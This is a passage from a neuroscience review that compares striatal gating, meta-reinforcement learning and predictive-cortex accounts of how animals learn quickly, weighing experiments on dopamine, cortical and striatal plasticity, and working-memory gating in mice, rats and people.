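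Recordings of 592 neurons in three mice suggest that the lesions removed a representation of which arrangement of rewards was in effect. About 30 percent of the neurons distinguished the two arrangements, whichever lever the mouse chose. The researchers also trained a program, called a decoder, to identify the arrangement from neural activity, using one type of trial from each arrangement. It also identified the arrangement on types of trial it had not been trained on, so the neurons represented the arrangement itself as well as particular combinations of lever and reward.

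Mishchanchuk and colleagues also cite evidence that the frontal cortex has to be active for dopamine to show signs of inference, and that inactivating the ventral hippocampus disrupts the representation of latent states in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. The hippocampus may identify the situation, and the frontal cortex may work out what it means for each action. The hippocampus also projects directly to the nucleus accumbens, so some of the information could bypass the frontal cortex. Either way, the recurrent network that performs the inference probably extends beyond the loop through the prefrontal cortex, striatum and thalamus.

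## Where the accounts conflict and what each predicts

The three accounts conflict less than they seem to. Evidence that the striatum matters for working memory does not by itself count against meta-RL, because the prefrontal network of Wang and Kurth-Nelson includes parts of the striatum and thalamus as well as cortex. They simulated this network as a single block of units so that the cause of each effect would be easy to find.

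The meta-reinforcement learning account is compatible with gating. Its simulations use LSTM units, which contain gates, and LSTMs inspired gating theory. Its proponents call striatal gating a "more detailed model" of the loop between the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, and they suggest repeating the simulations with it.

The bandit example shows how the two accounts could fit together. After a reward on the left, the variable $b$ has to rise by 1.10. The cortex could compute the new total, and the striatum could open a gate so that this total replaces the old one in memory. Dopamine would have trained the gate, as in PBWM, and the weights would stay fixed while the animal worked out which arm was better, as in meta-RL.

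Meta-RL needs only recurrence, not gates. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, produced it in a network of plain recurrent units. Gates mainly make remembering easier to learn, because an LSTM copies information from one step to the next by default, whereas a plain network has to learn a precise mapping to do so. Finding gates in the prefrontal cortex, or finding none, would therefore not rule out meta-RL.

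The predictive account also overlaps with meta-RL. In both, slow changes in synapses shape recurrent activity, which then adapts within a few trials. The two accounts differ mainly in what trains the cortex.

### Five disagreements

| Question | Striatal gating | Meta-RL | Predictive cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does dopamine train? | The striatal synapses that operate the gates | The whole prefrontal network, especially its recurrent connections | The striatum's estimates of value and choices of action |
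| Which synapses must change for the skill to develop? | Mainly those from cortex to striatum | Mainly those within the recurrent network | Those within the cortex and those from cortex to striatum |
| How does memory update? | In discrete steps, one stripe at a time | In whatever way earned reward during training | With each observation, as the estimate of the latent state changes |
| What carries learning from one trial to the next? | Stored items, and possibly new changes in striatal synapses | Activity in the prefrontal network | Activity in the cortex |
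| What limits transfer to a new task? | Whether the old gating rules still work | How closely the task resembles earlier ones | Whether the cortex can predict the new observations, and whether the old actions still pay |

The gating account is the least definite about learning between trials. PBWM was built to explain how an animal stores items, which could include the outcome of the last trial. But dopamine can also keep changing a trained animal's striatal synapses, so the model allows both kinds of learning.

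### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The next table gives the result that the simplest version of each account predicts.

| Experiment | Striatal gating | Meta-RL | Predictive cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt phasic dopamine during acquisition only | The cortex does not learn to store the right items | The cortex does not learn to track the latent state | The cortex tracks the latent state, but the animal chooses badly |
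| Block plasticity in the cortex before training | Mild impairment | Severe impairment | Severe impairment |
| Block plasticity in the striatum before training | Severe impairment | Uncertain, since the cortex might compensate | The cortex tracks the latent state, but the animal chooses badly |
| Block plasticity in either place after training | Little effect if stored items carry the learning | Fast learning survives | Fast learning survives |
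| Silence the striatum while the animal replaces one of two remembered items | The old item stays and the other is unharmed | Both items may suffer | The memory updates normally |
| Disrupt cortical activity between trials | The animal loses stored items but keeps any changes in striatal synapses | The animal loses what it has just learned | The animal loses what it has just learned |
| Let the animal experience a hidden structure without reward, then make reward depend on it | Little head start | Little head start | Clear head start |

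All three accounts predict that an animal will choose badly if it trains without normal phasic dopamine, so the dopamine experiment can distinguish them only if the researchers also record from the cortex. They could then restore dopamine and count how many trials the animal needs to catch up. If the cortex already tracks the latent state, only the striatum still has to learn, so the animal should improve quickly. The comparison group would have to see the same outcomes during training, because an animal with disrupted dopamine may try less and so have less to learn from.

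Blocking plasticity separates the accounts less clearly. Hattori and colleagues blocked it in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice and found that plasticity there is needed for efficient learning across sessions, but not for trial-by-trial learning in experts. Both meta-RL and the predictive account predict this result. A gating theorist could reply that PBWM's cortical layers also learn, and that trained gates can store recent outcomes without further changes in synapses. Blocking plasticity in the striatum is a poor test of meta-RL, which does not specify how much of the network's learning has to happen there.

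Silencing the striatum tests gating more directly, provided that researchers silence it both when a gate should open and at other times. If a gate opens only briefly, silencing the striatum while the animal is just holding an item should do no harm. But Hazy and colleagues do not settle the timing or scale of gating, and a gate might control anything from a single neuron to the entire prefrontal cortex. If every neuron had its own gate, the model would be close to an LSTM with its gates in the striatum. A gating theorist who chose the size and timing of the gates only after seeing the data could fit almost any pattern of impairment.

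Disrupting cortical activity between trials would show whether activity or synapses carry recent learning. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues cite two studies in which activity in the medial frontal and retrosplenial cortex tracked reward probabilities throughout the interval between trials, so there is relevant activity to disrupt. But the result could not distinguish meta-RL from the predictive account, because both make the same prediction, as would a gating model that stored recent outcomes in stripes.

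The unrewarded-exposure experiment better separates learning by predicting observations from standard meta-RL. Suppose an animal watches lights that follow one of two patterns, with a hidden switch between them, and weeks later the switch also determines which lever gives food. A cortex that learns by predicting observations would already track the switch when the food task begins. In standard meta-RL, exposure without any reward or expectation of reward produces no reward prediction errors, so nothing trains the network to track the switch.

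Meta-RL could still explain learning during unrewarded exposure if dopamine also signals errors in predicting neutral events. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), dopamine in the rat striatum responded less to a neutral sound once another neutral sound predicted it. The response returned when the sound came unexpectedly. On this explanation, dopamine would still train the prefrontal network, but the training signal would no longer be a pure reward prediction error, and meta-RL would be much closer to the predictive account.

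### The two predictions published in 2018

One of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's own two predictions is that disrupting phasic dopamine during initial training should interfere with the emergence of model-based control in tasks like the two-step task and Harlow's. It seems that no one has tested this directly. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues manipulated dopamine only in mice that already knew the task. Hattori and colleagues intervened during training, but they inhibited CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen, so their experiment does not show whether dopamine drove the changes. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* could not show how inference emerges, because the mice had about ten days of preliminary training before the recordings began.

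The closest evidence comes from earlier experiments that Costa and colleagues cite. Rats needed normal dopamine activity to learn that one neutral cue follows another, and blocking dopamine receptors disrupted the same kind of learning. Model-based control depends on associations like these, so the results fit the prediction. But learning that one cue follows another is very different from acquiring a learning algorithm over many tasks.

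A direct test should probably avoid the usual two-step task, which a well-trained animal can solve without planning. The version in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* also reverses which action usually leads to which state, so a fixed habit for each latent state stops working. If disrupting dopamine during training impaired performance on this version, the result would be more informative about model-based control than the same impairment on the usual task.

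The other prediction is that damaging or inactivating the prefrontal cortex, or the associated parts of the striatum, should eliminate model-based dopamine signals. There is more evidence on this prediction, some of which predates it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson cite a 2011 experiment by Takahashi and colleagues on rats with lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex. The rats' dopamine neurons largely stopped responding when an expected reward was omitted, and their responses to unexpected rewards were weaker and slower to adapt.

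Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) reported a closer test in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*. They gave mice an odour followed by a reward after a variable delay. Some mice always received the reward, while others received nothing on 10 percent of trials. The longer the second group waited, the more likely it became that no reward would come, so a late reward was more surprising. Dopamine responses to the reward in these mice grew with the delay. Inactivating the medial prefrontal cortex abolished this growth but did not change the dopamine pattern in the mice whose reward was certain.

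This is good evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex helps dopamine neurons' responses reflect a hidden state. However, the mice had no choices to make and did not learn a series of related tasks, so this is not quite the test that Wang and Kurth-Nelson described. The inactivation also left some expectation of reward intact, since the dopamine responses remained smaller than those to a completely unexpected reward.

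Costa and colleagues studied something closer to model-based value in the usual sense. Their rats learned that one sound predicted a second, and later that the second predicted food. Inactivating the lateral orbitofrontal cortex then reduced the dopamine response in the nucleus accumbens to the first sound, whose value the rats had to infer, but not to the second, which had been paired with food. The result is fragile because the groups had only eight and six rats and the difference was barely significant (P = 0.043). Also, in the control rats, the dopamine response was no larger to the first sound than to a comparison sound, so it is unclear how much of the response reflected inferred value before the inactivation.

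The striatal half of the prediction has the weakest support. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* compares lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex, hippocampus and ventral striatum, and concludes that they affect the representation of task states in complementary ways. But the ventral striatum may supply the value estimates behind all reward prediction errors, including those that don't require inference, so damage there does not isolate model-based signals. A better test would be to inactivate the dorsal striatal regions that form a loop with the dorsal prefrontal cortex, on which most of the meta-RL simulations were based.

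The evidence so far mostly supports meta-RL's prediction that silencing the cortex should remove inference from the dopamine signal, but it does little to favour meta-RL over its rivals. In the predictive account, the cortex also sends the striatum information about the latent state, so silencing the cortex should have the same effect. Early PBWM used the contents of prefrontal stripes as cues for its critic, so it would predict a similar result.

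The accounts differ on what the cortex supplies. Meta-RL attributes model-based dopamine signals to estimates of value from the prefrontal network. Starkweather and colleagues found that their results fit best if the medial prefrontal cortex conveys the probabilities of hidden states. Researchers who lesioned the orbitofrontal cortex had also expected that region to supply values, but *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that the results did not fit this hypothesis and made more sense if the lesions left the rats unable to tell apart states such as being at the left or right well. This slightly supports the predictive account, but it is not decisive because the meta-RL network includes parts of the striatum, which could turn information about states into values.

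### How far each account can be falsified

Recordings from trained animals are among the weakest tests for distinguishing the three accounts. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex of rats as they learned that food sites run out and recover. The rats' prefrontal activity came to reflect this rule before they saw the next outcome. Any of the three accounts could accommodate this result, since they all predict that a trained cortex will represent what the task requires, and the recordings do not show which signal trained it.

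Coddington (2023) reports that, in mice learning a simple conditioning task, dopamine seemed to set how fast behaviour changed instead of signalling an error. This would challenge all three accounts, but probably PBWM most, because it needs dopamine bursts and dips to push Go and NoGo neurons in opposite directions. Meta-RL could use any slow learning rule that increases reward, and the predictive account would need a new rule only for the striatum.

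The striatal gating account is the easiest to falsify because it specifies where the gates are. If an animal could replace one remembered item while the relevant part of its striatum was inactive, the account would be wrong about that memory. The rest of the model is easier to adjust. Its developers have already changed how dopamine assigns credit to gates in the model, and they could replace the critic while keeping the gates.

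Meta-RL is harder to falsify because a modeller can choose the type of unit, the tasks that the animal supposedly trained on, and the boundary of the network. If the hippocampus turns out to be necessary for inference, as the lesions by Mishchanchuk and colleagues suggest, the modeller can extend the network to include it. Dopamine's role in training is harder to remove from the account. If the cortex learned to track latent states equally well without phasic dopamine, the account would retain only the idea that some kind of slow learning produces fast learning, which the predictive account shares.

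The predictive account would be in doubt if unrewarded exposure did not speed up animals' later learning, or if the cortex only ever learned about hidden facts that affect reward. Its defenders could reply that the cortex has limited capacity and that attention favours whatever matters for reward. That is plausible, but if reward decides what the cortex learns to predict, the account becomes much harder to distinguish from meta-RL. The experiment would therefore need a hidden structure simple enough that limited capacity could not explain a failure to learn it.

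## Is fast learning carried by activity or by synapses?

Meta-RL and the predictive account both claim that a well-trained animal adapts to new odds through changes in activity, while its synapses stay much as they were. The traditional alternative is that dopamine keeps adjusting synapses in the striatum after every trial. An animal's choices may not decide between these, because one equation can describe both. The simple learning rule $V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$ is the same as

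$$V_t = (1-\alpha)V_{t-1} + \alpha r_t$$

If $V$ is the strength of a synapse, this update is ordinary reinforcement learning. If $V$ is the activity of a unit that feeds back to itself, the feedback weight is $1-\alpha$, the input is $\alpha r_t$, and no synapse has to change. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $V$ starting at 0, two rewards of 1 in a row raise $V$ to 0.75 in either case. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by intervening.

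| Intervention after two rewards | If a synapse stores $V$ | If activity stores $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Block synaptic change, then give no reward | $V$ stays at 0.75 | $V$ falls to 0.375 |
| Silence the neurons briefly | $V$ is still 0.75 when they recover | $V$ returns to 0 |

Some synapses change for seconds or minutes after use and then return to normal, so they could carry fast learning without lasting changes. A value stored this way could survive a brief pause in neural activity, as well as treatments that prevent only lasting synaptic changes.

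### Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex

Hattori and colleagues carried out both interventions in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice. A mouse with its head held still waited for a tone and then licked a spout on its left or right. On every trial, the apparatus loaded each spout with a drop of water at a set probability. The two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.1 in some blocks of trials, and 0.525 and 0.175 in others. A new block began without warning every 60 to 80 trials.

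A loaded drop stayed in place until the mouse collected it, so an option became more likely to give a reward the longer the mouse went without choosing it. The first of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations had the same property.

Over several weeks, the mice came to follow recent rewards more closely, and their strategy became more consistent from day to day. In meta-RL terms, this improvement is the outer loop, and following the reward odds within a session is the inner loop.

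To block plasticity, the researchers used a virus that made orbitofrontal neurons produce a CaMKII inhibitor that works only under blue light. The inhibitor prevents synapses from strengthening without changing existing connections. The light came on for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive sessions. Five mice had the inhibitor, and five control littermates received the light without it. The person who trained them did not know which mice had the inhibitor.

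The two groups started out alike. From about the sixth session, the mice with the inhibitor relied less on past rewards and chose the richer spout less often than the controls. The inhibitor delayed their learning but did not prevent it, and they were still behind in the last ten sessions. They were as engaged in the task as the controls and no more biased towards one side.

Blocking cortical plasticity before training should impair learning severely according to meta-RL and the predictive account, but only mildly according to striatal gating. The observed effect, a long delay, falls between these predictions. Meta-RL could explain the remaining learning by the incompleteness of the block, which affected one prefrontal region and one route to stronger synapses. The mice had also completed about three weeks of preliminary training without the block. But the remaining learning could equally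 have taken place in the striatum. The result only moderately favours the accounts in which the cortex does much of the slow learning.

The researchers then trained another five mice to a stable, expert level with plasticity intact. They switched on the plasticity-blocking light on alternate days, for a total of ten days with the light and ten without. The light had no detectable effect on performance or on how much the mice relied on past rewards. Five mice are too few to rule out a small effect. However, a faulty inhibitor is an unlikely explanation, because the same light protocol had clearly slowed mice that were still learning the task.

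This is good evidence that experts do not follow the odds by strengthening orbitofrontal synapses through CaMKII. It doesn't rule out every kind of synaptic learning there, because the inhibitor doesn't affect short-term changes in transmitter release. It also doesn't distinguish between the three accounts.

### Silencing the same region

In a further experiment on expert mice, the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on about 13 percent of trials by exciting its inhibitory neurons with light. In the main version, with six mice, the silencing lasted from half a second into the interval between trials until just before the mouse could choose. Past rewards then had almost no influence on the choice, and the mice instead fell back on a preference for one side. Silencing only one hemisphere had a similar effect, and the preferred side did not depend on which one was silenced, so a simple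 movement problem cannot explain the result.

After the silenced trial, the mice's reliance on past rewards largely recovered. If only orbitofrontal activity stored the recent outcomes, more than six seconds of silence should have erased them. Some recovery would happen in any case, because the light went off before the choice and the mouse could learn from the silenced trial's outcome. Evidence that outcomes from before the silence still influence choices made after it would be more informative, because another store must then have kept them.

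That store could be activity in other brain regions, which Hattori and colleagues propose help to maintain and update values, or it could be a set of synapses. So the experiment only partly supports the prediction that disrupting cortical activity between trials makes an animal lose what it has just learned. Orbitofrontal activity is necessary for using recent outcomes, but it may not be the only store of them.

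### Networks without gates

The researchers trained five artificial networks on the same task for comparison. Each had 50 recurrent units for the actor and 50 for the critic. The units had none of the gates of an LSTM, which the researchers considered unlike anything in a biological neuron. Their activity $y_t$ followed

$$y_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_y y_{t-1} + b)$$

The input $x_t$ included the last choice and whether it had earned a reward, but only for one step. Each trial lasted four or five steps, so the network had to carry this information through its recurrent connections $W_y$ until the next choice. The weights changed only at the end of each 500-trial session. After 300 sessions, the networks' choices followed the changing odds.

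If the weights had changed after every trial, the networks could have used those changes to follow the odds. The researchers updated the weights rarely so that the learning would happen in activity instead. The networks' success therefore shows that activity in plain recurrent units is enough for the task, but it cannot show that mice solve it in the same way.

The networks resembled the mice in some ways. In both, activity came to represent values more stably during training as their strategies became more stable. Silencing 30 percent of a network's units just before a choice also reduced its reliance on past rewards.

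But the networks learned to alternate between the spouts, which takes advantage of uncollected water staying available, while the mice mostly chose the spout with the higher assigned odds. The signal most directly relevant to choosing, the difference in value between left and right, became stronger with training in the networks but did not increase significantly in the mice. The networks and mice therefore shared a broad arrangement of slow and fast learning but learned different algorithms.

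Hattori and colleagues did not manipulate dopamine or striatal plasticity, so their results leave open what trained the mice's cortex.

### How slow learning changes prefrontal activity

If slow plasticity builds a circuit that learns, training should change how activity responds to an outcome. In a preprint, Sun and colleagues examined this by recording 70 to 500 medial prefrontal neurons at a time in four rats. The rats looked for food in a maze with three patches, each with two ports. Each port had a baseline probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 of giving food.

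After the rats had practiced for one or two weeks, the researchers introduced the depletion rule. Returning to a port without leaving its patch lowered the chance of food there, and moving to another patch restored it. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials under this rule. The rule stayed the same, but the researchers changed the ports' basic odds between sessions, so the rats had to relearn which patch was best each time.

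At first the rats usually stayed in a patch until the food ran out. Within a week, they learned to leave the best patch for a short visit elsewhere and then return. They often returned even when they had found food on the visit, which an animal that simply repeats rewarded choices would not do.

The researchers used the neural activity to estimate switch value, their term for how attractive it is to leave the current patch. On the first day, finding food in a newly entered patch lowered this value. In later sessions the value rose despite the food, as it should if the rat expects the patch to run out. In three of the four rats, the value also began to fall more sharply when the rat entered a new patch, before it knew whether there was food.

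Meanwhile, the average strength with which single neurons encoded value and other task features did not change systematically. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a neuron fires two extra spikes for every unit of switch value both before and after learning, so its coding strength is constant. If food lowers the value by one unit before learning and raises it by one unit afterward, the neuron's response to food changes from two fewer spikes to two more. The neuron still encodes value in the same way, but the rule that moves activity from one state to the next has changed.

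Meta-RL predicts this kind of change, but the study did not examine synapses. The synapses involved could be in the medial prefrontal cortex or in regions that send signals to it, including the hippocampus and the striatum. The recordings also cannot show that prefrontal activity stores the estimate from trial to trial, since another region could supply it again on each trial.

### Blocking striatal receptors in trained animals

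Legaria, Barrett and colleagues (2026) ran the closest striatal counterpart to the experiment on expert mice, in *N-Methyl-D-Aspartate receptors control in vivo striatal calcium and the updating of action*. They trained 21 mice on a feeding device with two ports. One port gave a food pellet 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swapped after every 30 pellets. After at least two weeks of training, the mice received a drug that blocks NMDA receptors in the dorsomedial striatum. Many lasting changes at synapses from cortex to striatum require these receptors.

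The drug made the mice about 15 percent less likely to repeat a rewarded choice, and it reduced the influence of earlier rewarded trials by about 38 percent. It had no significant effect on how they responded to unrewarded trials. In a simpler task where the same port always gave the reward, five other mice remained accurate under the drug.

Taken at face value, this result contradicts the prediction that fast learning survives without new plasticity. The selective effect on rewarded trials also makes sense if dopamine bursts after rewards normally strengthen striatal synapses. *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* reports a similar pattern when nigral dopamine neurons were inhibited, but only in the first reversal. The mice in the drug experiment had practised reversals for weeks.

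But the drug also disrupted striatal activity, in addition to blocking plasticity. Infusing it into the striatum removed most of the brief rises in calcium there, and injecting it into the body cut bursts of firing in the striatum by about half. This disruption could damage the inner loop directly or stop gates from opening. Results from the simpler task do not rule out either explanation, because a mouse can do that task without keeping track of recent outcomes.

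A common difficulty with NMDA blockers is that they can impair responses already learned as well as new learning. *NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens connects reward-predictive cues to approach responses* (2019) reports that blocking these receptors also weakened a response the animals had already partly learned. To isolate the effect on learning, the researchers gave a comparison group the same number of cue-reward pairings and later tested both groups without the drug.

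One result is less favourable to the synaptic explanation. In *N-methyl-D-aspartate receptor-mediated glutamate transmission in nucleus accumbens plays a more important role* (2014), rats received another NMDA blocker in the dorsomedial striatum before a reversal and showed only a nonsignificant trend towards slower learning. They attempted the reversal on the third day of the procedure, so they had far less practice than the mice. If practice shifts learning from synapses to activity, the drug should have impaired the rats' learning more than the mice's.

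The effects of other manipulations depend on where in the striatum researchers intervene. In *Dorsal and ventral striatal dopamine D1 and D2 receptors differentially modulate distinct phases* (2020), rats learned a series of visual reversals. Blocking D2 receptors in the dorsal striatum impaired reversal learning, but blocking them in the core of the nucleus accumbens improved the early stages of learning. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning is causally supported by Anterior Cingulate Cortex and Striatum* (2025), electrical stimulation of the striatum improved learning in two subjects. Both studies show that the striatum influences flexible learning, but neither separates the effects of its plasticity from those of its activity.

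### How quickly striatal synapses can learn

Striatal plasticity could contribute to learning within a session only if it is fast enough. In *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* (Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues, 2022), mice received water after a half-second tone. They began licking in anticipation after about 40 pairings, well within an hour. A CaMKII inhibitor in the nucleus accumbens abolished this learning, while the same inhibitor in the prefrontal cortex had no significant effect.

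So mice needed the enzyme in the striatum to learn a new association within a session, whereas expert mice did not need it in the orbitofrontal cortex. The comparison is imperfect because the mice in the striatal experiment were novices and made no choices. A process that needs 40 pairings would also be too slow to reliably track odds that change every 60 to 80 trials, although a trained animal might learn more from each trial.

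Learning also succeeded only when the reward came soon enough. Water delivered up to one second after the tone began was effective, but water delivered two seconds after was not. This loosely fits the assumption by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues that dopamine at the outcome came too late to strengthen the preceding choice. It fits less well with the long-lasting tags in newer versions of PBWM, though other parts of the striatum may have longer traces.

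A single experience can be enough to change striatal synapses. In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* (Piette, Hubert and colleagues, 2026), mice that came into contact with a piece of sticky tape tended to avoid it a day or more later. Brief contacts strengthened connections from cortex to the dorsolateral striatum. This change depends on endocannabinoids, signalling molecules that act on the same receptors as cannabis. When the researchers deleted one of these receptors from cortical neurons, 18 percent of mice with a brief contact learned to avoid the tape, compared with 63 percent of controls.

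Blocking NMDA receptors did not impair this learning, so experiments that block only those receptors could miss a fast kind of striatal plasticity. But the task involved avoidance and a memory that lasted at least a day, while a bandit task requires an animal to keep revising its estimate. In addition, the stimulation pattern that strengthened synapses in the dorsolateral striatum did not strengthen them in slices of the dorsomedial striatum, where Legaria and colleagues infused their drug.

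### Learning that the striatum drives but does not store

Even if learning needs the striatum, the memory may be stored elsewhere. In *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, Reinhold, Iadarola and colleagues (2025) taught mice to reach for a food pellet after an artificial cue. To produce the cue, they used light to activate neurons in the visual cortex that project to a rear part of the striatum. They could then silence most of the activity in that part of the striatum for one second at a time.

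Silencing it at every cue for 20 days almost abolished learning. Nine silenced mice improved by 0.12 and seven controls by 0.77 on a standard measure of how much more often the mice reached just after the cue than just before it. The silenced mice began to learn once the silencing stopped. But silencing made no difference in mice that already knew the task. It did not even remove improvements that mice had made earlier in the same session.

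A successful reach after the cue normally made the mice more likely to reach after the cue on the next trial. Silencing the striatum during the reach or immediately after it prevented this increase, but silencing that ended before the reach did not. The striatum seems to have helped change connections elsewhere, possibly in a pathway involving the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that the trained mice needed to respond to the cue.

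This is a problem for the idea that synapses from cortex to striatum are the main store of what an animal has learned. It does not directly test meta-RL's inner loop, because the mice were learning a fixed association for the first time, and an improvement on the next trial can then be one small step of the outer loop. Fast behavioural change is therefore not enough to show that activity carries the learning. The researchers also manipulated activity instead of plasticity, so they did not test what happens when striatal synapses alone stop changing.

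### Models in which synapses learn quickly

Several models learn quickly without relying on recurrent activity alone. *CBGTPy* (2025) describes a simulated loop through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus in which rewards and dopamine change the weights from cortex to striatum during a choice task. After each choice, activity persists in the channel for the chosen action until dopamine arrives, so that the synapses responsible for that action are strengthened or weakened. Users can switch off this plasticity while keeping the rest of the circuit, so the model can help predict the effects of blocking plasticity alone.

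*A Mechanistic Understanding of the Different Factors Affecting Adaptation and Flexibility* (2026) also models reversal learning in the basal ganglia with changing synapses. Its Hebbian learning rule changes each connection according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. In both models, the modellers supply the rule for fast learning, whereas a meta-RL network has to acquire its rule through training. The two models can therefore learn without a long history of related tasks, but a rule that updates only the chosen option cannot explain the inferred values in Bromberg-Martin's reversal experiment.

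A third model combines the two mechanisms. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity in dCA1 and medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2026) describes a recurrent network with one part for the medial orbitofrontal cortex and another for the hippocampus. Its connections become more or less effective depending on their recent activity. The model reproduced the main features of efficient learning and of flexible updating when a goal changed.

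A network like this could explain both results in the expert mice, because its short-term synaptic changes might not need CaMKII and could restore information about recent outcomes after a brief silence. The model shows only that this is possible, but it suggests that the choice between activity and synapses is too simple. Temporary synaptic changes that follow recent activity and then fade are much more like the inner loop than like the slow changes that build it.

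### A cleaner test in the striatum

No one seems to have repeated the plasticity block in the striatum of expert mice with a comparably selective inhibitor. To do this, researchers would put the light-activated CaMKII inhibitor into the dorsomedial striatum of mice that already follow reversals and switch it on during alternate sessions. They would also need to check that the inhibitor leaves striatal firing normal and prevents the same mice from learning a new association that depends on this region.

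If the mice still followed reversals, the case for learning through activity would be much stronger, although endocannabinoid-dependent plasticity might remain. If the mice no longer followed reversals, both meta-RL and the predictive account would be wrong about how mice learn within a session on this task. Either result would be compatible with striatal gating, which allows both kinds of learning.

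The best evidence so far, from the expert mice, makes it more likely than not that activity carries a large part of fast learning after training. But the drug experiment in the dorsomedial striatum is a serious reason to doubt that activity carries all of it.

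## Does working memory need a separate gate?

The main claim of the striatal gating account is that the striatum controls when the prefrontal cortex stores something new. This is a claim about memory, not about learning from one trial to the next. Meta-RL and the predictive account don't require a separate controller for this.

Any system that replaces one remembered item while keeping another has to treat the two differently, so in a loose sense it has a gate. The disagreement is over whether the gate is separate from the memory, with its own neurons and its own way of learning. If it is, an experimenter should be able to disable the gate and leave the memory intact. The animal would then remember what it had already stored but fail to store anything new.

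### Silencing the striatum while mice remember

In *Regulation of working memory switches from striatal dopamine D2-receptor to D1-receptor neurons*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this one. A mouse ran to one arm of a T-shaped maze, waited 10 to 60 seconds, and then had to choose the other arm. The researchers used light to silence or activate neurons in the dorsomedial striatum during the first run, the delay or the choice. They targeted D1 neurons, which open gates in PBWM, separately from D2 neurons, which keep gates closed. Most groups had 9 to 13 mice.

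In PBWM, a gate should open when the mouse visits the first arm and then stay closed during the delay.

| Manipulation | Prediction if the gate opens briefly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silence D1 neurons during the first run | The mouse fails to store the location | No significant effect |
| Silence D1 neurons during the delay | No harm, and perhaps better protection | Better memory after longer delays |
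| Activate D1 neurons during the delay | Other information overwrites the location | Worse memory after longer delays |
| Silence D2 neurons during the delay | The gate opens too easily and memory suffers | Better memory after a 10-second delay |
| Activate D2 neurons during the delay | No harm, and perhaps better protection | Worse memory after a 10-second delay |

The D1 results during the delay fit PBWM well. If stray gate openings overwrite the memory, silencing D1 neurons should protect it and activating them should damage it. But PBWM also predicts that silencing D1 neurons during the first run would stop the mouse from storing the location, and it did not. D2 neurons should also have had the opposite effect to D1 neurons, but activity in either group harmed memory. Chen and colleagues propose that the two groups work as a relay, with D2 neurons influencing memory over short delays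 and D1 neurons over long ones.

Weak light probably does not explain the missing effect during the first run. In a lever version of the task, the same mice received light in every phase, and silencing either group of neurons improved accuracy during the delay and the choice but not during the sample phase. A more serious problem is that striatal neurons inhibit one another. When the researchers silenced one group, a chemical marker of activity rose mainly in cells that the light did not directly affect. Silencing D2 neurons may therefore have changed the activity of D1 neurons, so the net effect on any gate is uncertain.

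Wilhelm, Sych and colleagues (2023), in *Striatum-projecting prefrontal cortex neurons support working memory maintenance*, used a similar maze but silenced the prefrontal neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum. They silenced these neurons in the left hemisphere of seven trained mice, on a random half of trials. Silencing had no significant effect during the visit to the first arm or during the choice. Silencing between the two lowered accuracy from 84.3 to 70.7 percent when the first arm was on the left, but had no significant effect when it was on the right.

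Silencing the neurons impaired maintenance but not storage, which is the reverse of what disabling a gate should do. A gating theorist could reply that the gate opened late. Wilhelm and colleagues counted the maintenance period from when the mouse turned back from the first arm, so a gate that opened as the mouse left would have opened during that period. The silenced neurons may also have been part of the memory itself. The light reached their cell bodies in the prefrontal cortex, so it could have disrupted activity there as well as the signal to the striatum.

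Experiments on the thalamus show a similar pattern. Wilhelm and colleagues summarise earlier work in which the pathway from the mediodorsal thalamus to the prefrontal cortex was essential for sustaining prefrontal activity during the delay. The reverse pathway mattered mainly for retrieving the memory and making the choice. Mice needed a third pathway, from the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex, to store the location.

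PBWM is compatible with a gate that opens briefly or one that stays open for as long as the memory lasts, and the thalamic result would fit a gate that stays open. But silencing D1 neurons during the delay should then have closed the gate and erased the memory, whereas the mice in Chen's experiment remembered better. The mouse results therefore fit neither version well, at least for remembering a location in this task.

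The mouse experiments don't settle whether selective updating needs a separate gate, because the mice only had to remember one location at a time. PBWM's gates are most useful when an animal has to replace one item while keeping another. A mouse that stores a single location may be able to rely on strong input from the hippocampus, without needing the striatum to choose where the information goes.

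### Filtering in people

Some of the best human evidence concerns filtering, the ability to keep irrelevant items out of memory. In a brain imaging experiment by McNab and Klingberg, activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia before the items appeared was associated with how well people filtered and how much they could remember. Soni and Frank also cite Baier and colleagues' research on patients with brain lesions as evidence that filtering relies on the basal ganglia.

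The imaging result cannot show that the striatum controls the filter. The striatum receives signals from the prefrontal cortex, so its activity could rise when a person prepares to ignore something even if the cortex does all the filtering. Lesions are better evidence because they show what happens when part of the circuit is missing. But a lesion is present while a patient learns the task, stores the items, keeps them in mind and responds, so its effect on storage cannot be isolated. Lesion evidence also does little to distinguish gating from meta-RL, whose recurrent network includes parts of the striatum.

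### Networks without built-in gates

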